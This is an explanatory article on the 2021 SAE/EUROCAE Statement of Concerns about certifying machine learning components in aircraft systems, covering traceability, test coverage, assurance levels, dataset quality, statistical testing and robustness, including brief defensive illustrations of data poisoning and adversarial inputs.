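# SAE AIR6988 / EUROCAE ER-022: the 2021 Statement of Concerns on AI in aeronautical systems

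## What the report is and how aircraft systems are normally assured

*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (hereafter the Statement of Concerns) is a technical report published jointly in spring 2021 by two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States (as AIR6988) and EUROCAE in Europe (as ER-022). It deals with machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program's behavior comes from examples rather than instructions written by a programmer. A joint committee asked whether the existing standards that manufacturers follow to get aircraft and air traffic systems approved would still work for products containing such programs. The committee concluded that many of the standards' objectives still hold, but that trained neural networks do not fit the part that relies on readable requirements, documented links between requirements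 and code, and measurements of how much of the code the tests have run.

### Origin and status

Both bodies announced AI groups on 19 June 2019, the week of the Paris Airshow. SAE International (2019) gave its committee, G-34, the task of proposing standards for AI in aviation, beginning with systems critical to performing and managing flight. EUROCAE's *New working group* (2019) set a more immediate job for its own group, WG-114: a "comprehensive statement of concerns" about current industrial standards, due within six months. The two groups merged that same month. Members drafted the text between September 2019 and May 2020, SAE dated its issue 30 April 2021, and EUROCAE announced its own on 5 May, so the six-month job took almost two years. (Some catalogues give other dates. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the report under 31 December 2020, but slides that the joint committee prepared for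 the US aviation authority, EUROCAE and SAE International's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), repeat the April date.)

The joint committee had more than 500 engineers and researchers by February 2021, according to *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a keynote by three committee leaders from Airbus and Thales. Aircraft and engine manufacturers, component suppliers and airlines took part. So did the aviation authorities of the United States, the European Union, Canada and Brazil, which will eventually have to decide whether to accept what the committee writes. Their participation helped the committee learn early what regulators would ask for, but it did not mean they had approved anything in the text.

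The catalogue entry, SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), classes the Statement of Concerns as an information report, whereas SAE's main guideline for aircraft development is a recommended practice. The Statement defines no guidance and binds nobody, so the trade publication AIN (2021) was wrong to introduce it as "new guidance" on adopting AI safely. The announcement, EUROCAE's *ER-022* (2021), describes it better, as a gap analysis that checks each standard against the way machine learning projects work, plus a list of concerns to settle before anyone can write a means of compliance. A means of compliance is a method that an aviation authority accepts for showing that a product meets a rule, and a manufacturer cannot use the Statement of Concerns as one. The committee meant it as groundwork for a later standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

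### One requirement, from the aircraft down to the code

The standards under review all serve development assurance. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines this as the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

Testing alone once seemed more nearly adequate. In the early years of aviation, engineers assumed that any single part might fail and checked that the airplane would survive it. As aircraft gained more systems, the FAA began in 1982 to assign probabilities to system failures. Neither approach suits software well. Engineers can estimate from service records how quickly a valve wears out, but a programming mistake is in every copy of the program from the first day and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise. In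 1998 an advisory working group warned the FAA that techniques suited to simple, conventional systems might not give adequate safety coverage for highly integrated electronic ones. Authorities and manufacturers therefore came to examine how a system was developed as well as how the finished product behaves.

For example, the US rule for large airplanes, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1337*, requires a means of showing the crew how much usable fuel each tank holds. The fuel gauge must read "zero" in level flight when the only fuel left is the unusable supply, which cannot be relied on to feed the engines.

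Engineers begin at the level of the whole aircraft, following ARP4754A, the SAE guideline in force when the committee did its review. (SAE replaced it with ARP4754B in December 2023.) They name the function, which is to tell the crew how much fuel they can use, and ask what would happen if that function was lost or gave a wrong answer. They then assign it to a system of tank probes, a computer and a display, and turn the rule into a requirement with figures. Suppose the unusable supply is 20 kilograms. The system must then show zero when 20 kilograms remain. Before building anything, the engineers validate this requirement, which in aviation means checking that it is correct and complete. They ask, for instance, whether it covers a climb, when the fuel runs to the back of the tank, and what the display should show if a probe fails.

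Next they divide the requirement among the components, which the standards call items. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) refers to DO-254 for guidance on electronic hardware and to DO-178C for guidance on software. The circuit that reads the probes to a given accuracy therefore falls under DO-254, and the program under DO-178C. The program's requirement might be to subtract 20 kilograms from the measured quantity and to output zero if the result is zero or less. A programmer refines this requirement and writes a few lines of code.

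Traceability means recording the links at every step, in both directions, between the rule, the system requirement, the software requirement, and the lines of code and tests. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that its purpose is to let developers justify each line of code on board as the implementation of some requirement.

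Testers then write tests from the requirement, not from the code. They check that an input of 20 kilograms gives zero, 21 gives one, and 19 gives zero rather than minus one. They also simulate a failed probe. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code have executed, a measurement called structural coverage. If a branch never ran, such as a correction for steep climbs, the developers have to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the branch may be something nobody asked for that could have unwanted effects in flight. Structural coverage can reveal code that the requirement-based tests did not reach, but full coverage does not prove that the code is correct.

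For air traffic systems on the ground, developers use DO-278A and ED-153 in place of DO-178C, each with its own scale of rigor.

None of these standards is law. The rule states the required outcome, and the authorities recognize the industry standards as one acceptable way to demonstrate it. An applicant may propose another method, which the FAA agrees to consider. In principle, a company could already seek approval for a machine learning component with its own argument, but it would have to persuade the authority without a recognized standard. The joint committee set out to remove this difficulty.

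### Assurance levels

The amount of this work depends on how bad a failure would be, since doing all of it for every reading light would be wasteful. The FAA sorts failures into five classes, from those with no effect on safety to catastrophic ones, which cause multiple deaths and usually the loss of the airplane. For hardware that wears out, each class has a tolerable probability of failure. No one can calculate a comparable failure rate for design mistakes in software, so the class instead sets an assurance level, which determines how rigorously developers must work. Level A is the strictest, and level E, for software whose failure has no safety effect, has almost no requirements.

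The table gives figures from the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), guidance for smaller airplanes, for the primary system that performs a function.

| Worst effect of failure | Light single-engine airplane: probability per flight hour, level | Commuter airplane: probability per flight hour, level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | below 10⁻⁶, C | below 10⁻⁹, A |
| Hazardous | below 10⁻⁵, C | below 10⁻⁷, B |
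| Major | below 10⁻⁴, C | below 10⁻⁵, C |
| Minor | below 10⁻³, D | below 10⁻³, D |
| No safety effect | no requirement | no requirement |

The figures for light airplanes come from accident history. In restricted visibility, these airplanes had roughly one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours (10⁻⁴ per hour). According to accident databases, about a tenth of these accidents were due to the airplane's own systems, which gives 10⁻⁵. The FAA assumed that each airplane had about ten potentially catastrophic failures and divided the 10⁻⁵ equally among them, which allows 10⁻⁶ for each. Larger airplanes have a better record, and the FAA holds them to a stricter limit.

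In a light airplane, the FAA rates both a lost fuel display and a misleading one as minor, because pilots have to calculate their fuel range and endurance anyway when they plan the flight. Level D would normally be enough. In the same guidance, losing an engine thrust display is also minor, but a wrong reading without warning is hazardous, since a crew may act on a number that looks right. Airliner makers can't simply use the light-airplane rating for fuel displays. When the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed stricter rules on fuel indication in *Large Aeroplanes protection against fuel low level and fuel exhaustion* (2011), it cited incidents and accidents in which large airplanes had run low on fuel or lost engines through fuel starvation.

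The level therefore depends on what the component does in a particular aircraft, regardless of the technology it uses. A neural network that replaced the fuel calculation program would be assigned the same level, and its developers would have to establish the same confidence in it.

### How a machine learning project runs

A neural network is a very long arithmetic expression containing adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody writes the weights by hand. To build a network for the fuel gauge, engineers might collect thousands of records, each pairing probe readings and the aircraft's tilt with the actual quantity of fuel in the tank. They would remove faulty records, put the rest into a common format and split them into three datasets.

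A learning algorithm uses the training dataset to adjust the network's weights until its estimates come close to the true quantities. Engineers use the validation dataset to compare versions of the network, such as a larger and a smaller one, alternating between training and comparison until they settle on a design. They keep the test dataset aside until then. Because they chose the version that did best on the validation data, its score there is likely to overstate its performance, and only data that played no part in any choice can give a fair estimate of performance on new flights. This use of "validation", to mean comparing and tuning models, differs from its use in aviation, where validating a requirement means checking that it specifies the right thing.

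In the Statement of Concerns, the joint committee divides a typical project into seven phases, from system definition to operation. The early and late phases would be familiar to anyone who has worked with ARP4754A. Vidot and colleagues, including Christophe Gabreau, who also co-chaired WG-114, group the new work in between into three stages. Data management involves collecting, cleaning, labeling and splitting records. Design starts with the three datasets and ends with a frozen model, whose weights no longer change. Implementation turns that model into software or hardware for the aircraft's own computer. A person decided that the conventional gauge should subtract 20 kilograms and wrote that down, whereas any such subtraction in the learned gauge is spread across the weights. Much of what written requirements used to specify is now determined by the data.

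### What the committee left out

The joint committee considered only machine learning, although AI also includes systems that reason from rules written by experts. Engineers can read and trace such rules, but Gabreau and colleagues said that with data-driven models it becomes difficult to relate software code to requirements. Their roadmap left other AI technologies to a second issue of the future standard. The committee also kept to technical concerns, because its work was meant to support a development standard, which can specify what evidence engineers should produce but can hardly settle whether society wants a given use of AI.

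Of the restrictions on scope, the limit to offline learning has the largest practical effect. A scope note in the catalogue entry for EUROCAE's 86-page report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), explains the term. Engineers train the model on historical data in a separate environment and switch learning off before the model goes into service. The aircraft may collect data for later retraining, but this also takes place in the separate environment, and the retrained model enters service as a new version. According to the note, the committee postponed online learning, in which the system continues to learn and adapt while it operates, until after it had published the standard.

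Offline learning stays close to the existing way of approving aircraft, in which an authority examines one fixed design. Vidot and colleagues expected that, under this restriction, only the standards beneath the regulations would need to change. Offline learning also removes a concern raised in the committee's founding notice, in which EUROCAE attributed "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Training often involves chance, but a frozen model gives the same output for the same input if the computer does the arithmetic the same way each time.

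The committee saw three dangers in online learning, which would remove that fixed design. First, the system could drift from acceptable behavior. A gauge that kept adjusting its weights might learn from a slowly failing probe and move away from what the authority had approved, without being retested. Second, aircraft of the same type could come to differ. Two that left the factory identical would learn from different routes and weather, so test results for one would no longer apply to the other. Third, accidents would become harder to investigate. Investigators can rerun the recorded inputs through the same version of a frozen model, but if the model was still learning, they would first have to establish what its weights were at the moment of the accident.

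## Requirements, traceability and test coverage when behavior is learned

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee presented its gap analysis in section 4 of the Statement of Concerns. It assessed each standard's objectives for applicability (whether an objective still makes sense when part of the product is a trained model) and sufficiency (whether the accompanying guidance is enough for a developer to meet the objective).

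An objective can make sense for a neural network even when the guidance for meeting it does not fit. For example, it makes sense to require that a network's design trace to its requirements, but the guidance assumes that a person wrote the design and can give the reason for each part. Configuration management, or keeping track of versions, has fewer problems. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) judged in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that developers can meet those objectives for data of any kind, although very large datasets need extra care.

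The committee ran both tests on a single scenario, a feed-forward network trained offline. In such a network, values pass from input to output without looping back. Using one scenario kept the work manageable, but the findings do not apply to all machine learning. A decision tree, for instance, is a learned series of yes-or-no questions, and an engineer can read a small one in full.

### Requirements that sit partly in the data

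The written requirement for the conventional fuel gauge specifies the correct output for every input. Engineers tend to turn to machine learning when they cannot write such a requirement. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Airbus Helicopters and the French research center ONERA. A helicopter has no instrument that weighs it, so operators estimate its weight cautiously by adding up the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload. The team trained a network to estimate the weight during takeoff from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, sampled over about 12 seconds.

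No obvious formula connects those parameters to the weight, so the team could not specify the right output for a given input. Instead, they wrote a statistical requirement that the average error on the test dataset stay below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight, and they measured 1.9%. Anyone can read and test this requirement, but it only limits the average error. It doesn't specify the relation between engine power and weight, which the model learns from the recorded flights. It also allows a few large errors among many small ones, which a rule for each input would not.

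*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that reads airport signs from a camera image. The paper treats the datasets as high-level software requirements because the data directly define what the system does. It then sets requirements for the data, including that the images come from three named airports, cover fair weather, rain, snow and fog, and be taken from 10 to 16 meters away.

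This approach can become circular, as Gabreau and colleagues pointed out in 2021. If the dataset is the specification, there is nothing to check the dataset against. Suppose a badly calibrated reference instrument recorded 20 kilograms too much fuel in every training record for the fuel gauge. The network would learn the error and still pass tests that used data from the same instrument. Engineers would notice only if they had a requirement from outside the data, such as the rule that the gauge must read zero when only unusable fuel is left. Gabreau and colleagues concluded that there must be system-level specifications independent of the dataset.

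The severity of the problem depends on whether anyone can write that independent specification, and for some tasks one already exists. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studied two simplified collision avoidance systems, for which a large table lists the right advisory for every combination of inputs on a grid. The full-scale tables do not fit in the memory of current avionics, so engineers train a network to reproduce them in less space, and the table serves as the specification. The team compared the network with the table at every grid point, found configurations that matched at least 97% of the entries, and stored the exceptions in a small second table that overrides the network. Someone still has to validate the original table, and the comparison does not show how the network behaves between grid points, but there is no circularity. Airport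 signs have no such table. Engineers can specify that the system must read a sign in fog, but they rely on the images to define what a sign looks like in fog.

### Tracing and reviewing the weights

Traceability also breaks between the requirements and the design. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give three reasons why engineers cannot map a network's weights to requirements. A network may have millions of weights, and different inputs use different subsets of them, so no one can isolate the effect of one weight on the output. The weights' values come from training examples, not from physics or a requirement. The network's inner layers also form representations of the data that people cannot interpret.

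Developers can instead trace requirements to the data, but not from the data to individual weights. In the runway sign study, Dmitriev and colleagues tagged their image files so that a tool could link each data requirement to the files that met it. A reviewer could see from the links that 228 images met the fair-weather requirement and only 48 met the snow requirement. But training adjusts the same weights in response to many different examples, so no particular weight corresponds to the snow images. If the developers retrained the network without those 48 images, they could expect changes throughout it.

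Without these links, reviewers cannot do much of their usual work. Under DO-178C they read the detailed design to check that it is accurate and consistent. In their 2025 slides, EUROCAE and SAE International contrasted software designed "by humans for humans" with models that people cannot directly understand. Developers can run the model on test data and count this toward some of the review objectives, much as the standards already allow for simulation. This is weaker evidence because a test run covers only the fuel quantities tried, while a reviewer who reads "subtract 20" can reason about all of them.

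Engineers also disagree about how to classify a network's weights under DO-178C. The standard uses the term "parameter data items" for data, such as configuration tables, that change a program's behavior without changing its code. Developers can manage these items separately from the program. The Statement of Concerns identified a serious gap in applying this category to weights, although they seem to fit it. Dmitriev and colleagues explained in their 2022 paper that developers must verify all the behavior that results from the contents of such a file, which is practical for a short table but, in their view, impossible for a large network.

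Valot and colleagues nevertheless put the helicopter network's weights in this category, so that they could retrain it without changing the code. They limited the overall size of the weights and used a formal method to check that calculations inside the network stay within range. A checksum guards against corrupted files. These checks show that the program can handle the weights safely as numbers, but not that the resulting weight estimates are right, for which the team relied on the statistical requirement. The disagreement is therefore about whether an acceptable average error, measured on a test dataset, counts as verifying "all" behavior, which it does not on a literal reading of DO-178C.

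### A network with full coverage and six untested regions

Nobody can test every possible fuel quantity, so testers group the inputs that a requirement treats alike into equivalence classes and try a few from each. For the conventional gauge, all quantities above 20 kilograms in level flight form one class, because the same subtraction applies to all of them. The committee warned that such classes may not exist for a learned model, since no written rule ensures that the network treats similar inputs alike.

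A very small network is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a learned fuel gauge has two inputs: *x*, the quantity in kilograms that the probes indicate, and *y*, the angle in degrees by which the nose points up. It has three units, or nodes. Each one multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds a constant and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces any other sum with zero. The weights here are invented:

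- Unit 1 gives max(0, *x* − 20).
- Unit 2 gives max(0, *y* − 2).
- Unit 3 gives max(0, *x* + 5*y* − 50).

The gauge displays unit 1 minus unit 2 plus unit 3. If the correct reading is *x* − 20, minus one kilogram for every degree of nose-up angle beyond 2, with a minimum of zero, then unit 3 is a leftover from training that should not be there.

The program loops through the units, running the same few lines for each. It calculates the sum, keeps it if it is positive or sets it to zero otherwise, and adds the result to the total with the right sign. A tester now enters 30 kilograms in level flight. The sum for unit 1 is 10, so the program keeps it. The sums for units 2 and 3 are −2 and −20, so the program sets them to zero. The display correctly reads 10 kilograms. Every line has run and the program has taken both branches, so the tool reports full structural coverage. Even DO-178C's strictest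 coverage measure, which covers each condition within a decision, would require no more tests, because each decision here has only one condition.

Yet the test has exercised only one of the seven ways this network can calculate. Each of the three units switches between off and on at a straight line in the plane of the two inputs. Two lines divide the plane into at most four regions, and a third line can split at most three of those, which gives at most seven. With these weights, all seven exist.

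| Units switched on | Example: *x* (kg), *y* (degrees) | Displayed (kg) | Correct (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the test) | 30, 0 | 10 | 10 |
| none | 10, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 25, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 60, 0 | 50 | 40 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 60, 4 | 68 | 38 |
| 2 | 10, 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 10, 9 | −2 | 0 |

(Unit 3 can never be on by itself. If *x* is at most 20 and *y* at most 2, then *x* + 5*y* is at most 30, well short of 50.)

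Six regions remain untested, and the gauge is wrong in four of them. The requirement puts 30 and 60 kilograms in the same class, but the network calculates them differently and gets only one right. In this example, a test with a full tank would expose the fault, and a careful tester would probably include one, but nothing in the coverage report shows that it is needed. Testing every region is also infeasible in larger networks. A single layer of 100 such units with 10 inputs can have more than 19 trillion regions, and a camera image has thousands of inputs. Dmitriev and colleagues (2022) cite an earlier finding that one randomly picked input ran all of a network's code.

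The Statement of Concerns attributes the coverage problem to the fact that any input activates all the nodes "at some extent". This is true of networks built with smooth functions such as the sigmoid, whose output gets close to zero but never reaches it. It is not true of ReLU, which is very common. In the test above, two of the three units gave exactly zero and contributed nothing to the reading. The argument still holds, because it only requires that every input makes the program *calculate* every node. ReLU makes the problem worse, since the faulty unit 3 was switched off during the test and its weights could not affect the result.

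Some researchers have proposed measuring test coverage by counting the units that a set of tests switches on, instead of the lines of code it runs. In this network, a single test at 60 kilograms and 4 degrees would switch on every unit and again leave six regions untested.

### Findings by standard

The committee found gaps in DO-178C and its supplement DO-331, and in DO-254, ARP4754A and ED-153. The gaps in DO-178C are mainly the ones described above.

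DO-331 covers model-based development, in which engineers build an executable model of the software and may treat it as part of the requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues made use of the resemblance between such a model and a trained network, but they acknowledged that testing the model does not solve the traceability and coverage problems. Unlike a trained network, a conventional model is designed by an engineer who can explain it. The same two problems arise under DO-254 when a company builds the network into a programmable chip, because engineers must also trace the code describing the chip's circuits to requirements and cover it with tests.

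Whether ARP4754A suits machine learning is more open to dispute. Dmitriev and colleagues argued that its objectives treat a component as a black box, so developers can meet them for machine learning by standard methods. This is convincing for integration and testing, where the component's internals hardly matter, but less so for validating requirements. If some requirements concern data, engineers must decide whether they have listed every condition the data should cover, and ARP4754A was not written with that question in mind.

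The safety assessment standards remained largely applicable, since engineers can study the effects of a failure in the same way for a learned fuel gauge as for a conventional one. The committee also found almost no gaps in the security standards, but that finding was probably too optimistic, or at least provisional, because the committee has since returned to the subject. According to 2025 slides from EUROCAE and SAE International, the European group approved a new subgroup in July 2025 whose planned activities include a gap analysis of information security. EUROCAE lists a report on information security concerns as a draft due at the end of 2026.

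The committee did not have time to cover DO-330, on the qualification of software tools, or DO-333, on formal methods. The omission of DO-330 matters because a tool produces the weights in a machine learning project, and if people cannot review the weights, they have fewer chances to catch an error the tool introduced.

### The case for approval at low assurance levels

Existing standards may still allow some learned components. Dmitriev and colleagues reviewed the objectives for level D, the lowest level for which DO-178C sets any, and concluded that a developer can meet all of them for a learned component.

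The argument depends on classifying the trained network as "low-level requirements", meaning a design detailed enough to code from directly. Engineers write ordinary text requirements, train the network at the system level, and hand the finished model to the software team. At levels A to C, developers must show that low-level requirements are accurate and that tests cover them. These objectives do not apply at level D, and neither does structural coverage of the code. Testers check the finished program against the text requirements, with normal and abnormal inputs, as they would for any other program. The traceability and coverage problems remain, but the standard does not require anyone to solve them at level D.

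This seems a sound reading of DO-178C. It is also fair, since conventional software at level D gets no closer inspection. But the text requirements are still difficult to write, and a system that passes can still have learned from a poor dataset. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) appear to accept this in their later work on level D, *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*. They kept the DO-178C processes as a base and added checks of the data, the model and its use by people. They tried the method on a system that identifies military and civilian vehicles from the air. Among other things, they found that noise degraded the system's performance and that some image records lacked details of lighting or weather. The level D objectives would not necessarily have revealed either problem.

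They also combined the results into a score out of 100, with 90 or more counting as "optimal assurance". The score is a weighted sum, so strength in one area can hide weakness in another, which makes the individual checks more useful than the total. With equal weights, a project that got 100 for development, quality assurance and configuration management but only 60 for verification would still score 90.

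At level C, the case also relies on the system's architecture. In the runway sign study, Dmitriev and colleagues ran two different networks side by side, programmed by different people and trained on images from different flight simulators. A conventional monitor suppresses the output if the networks disagree. Of the 23 additional objectives they examined, they met 14 directly and covered 4 by testing the model rather than the program on its target computer. They justified the remaining 5, including those on traceability and coverage, by the architecture alone. The architecture protects against mistakes that only one network makes, but not against both failing on the same image. Both networks learned from simulated scenes, so a real-world effect that neither simulator reproduces could mislead both.

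Durand and colleagues would treat the network as a black box and judge it by its measured failure rate across its operating conditions, much as engineers qualify hardware. Whether this is feasible depends heavily on the failure rate allowed. In their example, a system is allowed to fail to detect the runway once in 10,000 approaches. By simple statistics, about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence. For a catastrophic failure, where the limit is one in a billion, the number would be three billion. The methods reviewed here therefore reach their limits at about the same level of criticality. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown compatibility with conventional assurance up to level C for some applications, and consider standard methods insufficient above that level.

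For ground systems, the nearest equivalent to level D is probably SWAL 4, the lowest of the four levels in ED-153. EUROCAE and SAE International place SWAL 2 alongside level C in their draft standard, which would put SWAL 4 at around level D. The low-criticality argument should apply to SWAL 4 to the extent that it also omits objectives for detailed design and code. But Dmitriev and colleagues analyzed only the airborne standards, so a ground supplier would have to repeat the analysis for each objective in ED-153.

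## Data quality, generalization, robustness and explainability

If nobody can trace or review a network's weights, confidence in the network has to come largely from its data and from measurements of its behavior. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee discussed four related topics in sections 5 and 6.2.2 of the Statement of Concerns. Data quality is about the records a network learns from. Generalization is how well the network performs on new inputs of the kind its designers intended, and robustness is how well it copes with disturbed or abnormal ones. Explainability is the extent to which people can understand why the network gave a particular output. The committee wrote far more about data than about the other three.

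### Three datasets that each fall short

For example, the dataset for a network that finds the runway in camera images during an approach is correct if its records are true, so that an image tagged "snow" shows snow and the marked runway corners match the actual ones. The dataset has integrity if nothing has altered it since collection. It has traceability if engineers can follow each record back to its source and through every processing step.

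Completeness, sufficiency and representativeness are easier to confuse. A complete dataset covers every condition in the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system has to work. A sufficient one has enough examples of each condition to train the network or to support a claim about it. In a representative dataset, the conditions occur in about the same proportions as in service. Suppose engineers can choose among three datasets of 10,000 images (all figures are invented):

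| | Clear day | Clear night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of approaches | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Dataset A | 7,200 | 2,000 | 800 | 0 |
| Dataset B | 7,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Dataset C | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Dataset A is incomplete, and adding more daytime images will not fix that. Dataset B is complete and representative, but its 200 snow images are too few to show that the network misses fewer than one runway in 100 in snow. Showing that takes 299 snow images without an error, as explained below. Dataset C has plenty of snow images but is unrepresentative.

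Dataset C is also balanced, meaning it has similar numbers of examples of each kind. Engineers often want balanced training data, because a network trained on few snow images may learn little about snow, but balanced test data can give a misleading error rate. If the network fails on 0.1% of clear-day images, 0.2% of clear-night images, 1% of rain images and 5% of snow images, its error rate on dataset C is about 1.6%, while its expected rate in service is 0.29%. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the results if they know the true proportions.

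In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) argued that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population without knowing how that population is distributed. When the distribution is unknown, random selection partly solves the problem. If engineers pick recorded landing approaches at random, each condition will appear in roughly its true proportion, even if nobody knows that proportion. But the sample will represent only the approaches that somebody recorded, on existing routes with existing aircraft. Where random sampling is impractical, as it often is for images, Delseny and colleagues would accept an expert's judgment of the sample. If the operational design domain is not fully known, they would restrict the use of the model.

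Missing records do the most harm when they follow a pattern. Random recorder failures only make the dataset smaller, but a recorder that fails in the cold leaves out images of snow. Cleaning can also make the dataset less complete, because a record that looks like a sensor error may be a correct record of a rare event.

### Test data, labels and poisoning

A test dataset that closely resembles the training data is not independent, even if it was kept aside during training. A camera that takes ten pictures a second records 600 images in the last minute of an approach, and neighboring images are almost identical. If engineers split the images at random, most test images will closely match an image in the training dataset, and a network that has only memorized its examples will score well. Keeping all the images from a given flight or airport in the same dataset avoids this. The test dataset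 also becomes less independent if engineers keep changing the network in response to its test score.

Labeling errors limit how accurately a test can measure a network's failure rate. If one test label in 1,000 is wrong, even a perfect network will appear to fail once in 1,000 cases, which is ten times a limit of one in 10,000. Some labeling errors are slips, but others come from vague definitions. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a dictionary that defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out someone in a wheelchair. People labeling runway images would similarly need to know whether a closed runway counts.

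Simulators can help with completeness by supplying images that are rare or dangerous to collect, such as an approach in a snowstorm with a failing camera. They do little for representativeness, because engineers choose the proportions in a synthetic dataset and the images lack any effect that the simulator's programmers left out. Before relying on synthetic images as test evidence, engineers would need to show that the network behaves the same way on simulated and real versions of the same scenes.

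Developers also need configuration control over the data. Unless they record which version of the dataset, including its labels, produced each version of the network, they cannot reproduce the network or work out what a later correction to the data would affect.

An attacker who can add or alter training examples can poison the dataset. Suppose someone adds images of runways with a small yellow square beside them, all labeled "no runway". The network may learn to treat the square as a sign that there is no runway and perform normally otherwise. It would pass any test without yellow squares, and the attacker could trigger the failure later by placing a square near a real runway. A checksum detects only changes made after collection, so it would miss records that were false when they arrived. Traceability is more useful in that case, because engineers who discover a poisoned source can find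 and remove all the data that came from it, then retrain. Poisoning is a further reason to doubt the committee's finding that the security standards have almost no gaps, since the attack can succeed before there is any aircraft software to protect.

### How many tests 99.99% takes

A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. For example, a runway detector trained at one airport might rely on a particular hangar. The usual symptom is a low error rate on the training data and a higher one on the test data. Unrepresentative training data are a different problem, which testing cannot reveal if the test data have the same defect.

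The committee asked whether a classifier for sense-and-avoid, the function that lets an aircraft detect other traffic and keep clear of it, would need 99.99% accuracy, but did not answer the question. Accuracy alone is a poor measure because, if one image in 10,000 contains another aircraft, a program that always answers "no aircraft" is 99.99% accurate but misses every aircraft. Engineers would need separate limits for missed aircraft and false alarms.

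For a limit of one missed aircraft in 10,000 encounters, the number of failure-free tests is the same as in the previous section's runway example, about 30,000. It comes from a short calculation. If the true miss rate were exactly at the limit, the chance of getting through *n* independent tests without a miss would be 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To claim a lower rate with 95% confidence, engineers need enough tests to bring this chance down to 5%:

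*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

A single miss among the tests raises the number to about 47,400.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and representative. A camera running at 30 frames per second would produce 29,956 images in under 17 minutes, but they might show only a handful of encounters, and only the number of encounters counts. Unrepresentative data are worse, because they can void the result. For example, a classifier might never miss in daylight but miss one aircraft in 100 at dusk, when 5% of encounters take place. Its overall miss rate would be five in 10,000, which is five times the limit. With representative tests, it would have about one chance in three million of passing all 29,956 tests. If all the tests took place in daylight, it would pass no matter how many were run.

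Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, addressed the committee's question by deriving the accuracy a network needs from the safety required of the whole system. His example is a system that warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The crew should see the sign anyway, so a missing alert is a minor failure, with a limit of one in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divided this allowance among the system's parts and derived a limit of two missed signs per 10,000 taxi operations for the component that contains the network.

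The component processes 12 images of each sign and confirms a detection if the network finds the sign in at least six, so it fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses one image in ten and the misses are independent, the binomial formula puts the probability of failure at about 0.5 in 10,000, well within the limit. A network that detects signs in 90% of images can thus serve in a component that has to detect 99.98% of signs. By this reasoning, the committee's figure of 99.99% cannot be judged on its own, because the accuracy required of a sense-and-avoid classifier depends on how severe a miss would be and on how the rest of the system uses its output.

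The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent from one image to the next. If glare hides a sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the component fails on all 12 images together, it misses one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Pai accepts that the assumption does not hold for video. He uses it only to set requirements, and would have developers verify the component on real image sequences. This is reasonable, but it means that a 90% detection rate per image is not evidence that the component is safe. Showing directly, at 95% confidence, that the component meets the limit of two in 10,000 would take about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a missed sign.

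Establishing even the per-image figure takes many images. Pai wanted at most a one in 1,000 chance that the measured error rate would differ from the true one by more than 1.2 percentage points, which required 26,393 independent images. His formula is deliberately pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of the data. A normal approximation would require only about 6,800. He also left out false alarms, which he says makes his requirements too optimistic.

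### Disturbed inputs

A network can generalize well and still lack robustness. Delseny and colleagues also distinguish robustness from resilience, which is a property of the whole system. A runway detector is robust if it still finds the runway with rain on the lens, while the system is resilient if it stays safe when the detector fails, for instance because a monitor detects the failure and switches to another source of guidance.

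The committee distinguished natural, failure-induced and malicious disturbances. Rain and low sun are natural, while dead pixels and a damaged cable are failures. Malicious disturbances include adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to cause an error. Slight changes can be enough because their effects can add up over many pixels. Suppose a unit in the network adds up 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1 (an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors), each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. A change of 1/255 to every pixel is invisible to a person. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the sum typically moves by about 0.015. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a positive weight and lower every pixel with a negative one, which moves the sum by 5.9, almost 400 times as far. Testing with random noise is therefore a poor way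 to find adversarial inputs.

DO-178C requires testers to try abnormal inputs. These are easy to list for a conventional fuel gauge because a tank cannot hold a negative quantity or more than its capacity. A programmer can write a check that rejects both. Abnormal camera images are harder to define, because every pixel may be within its permitted range while the image shows fog, a hand over the lens or a road that resembles a runway. Writing a rule that separates valid images from invalid ones may be as hard as the recognition task that led engineers to use machine learning.

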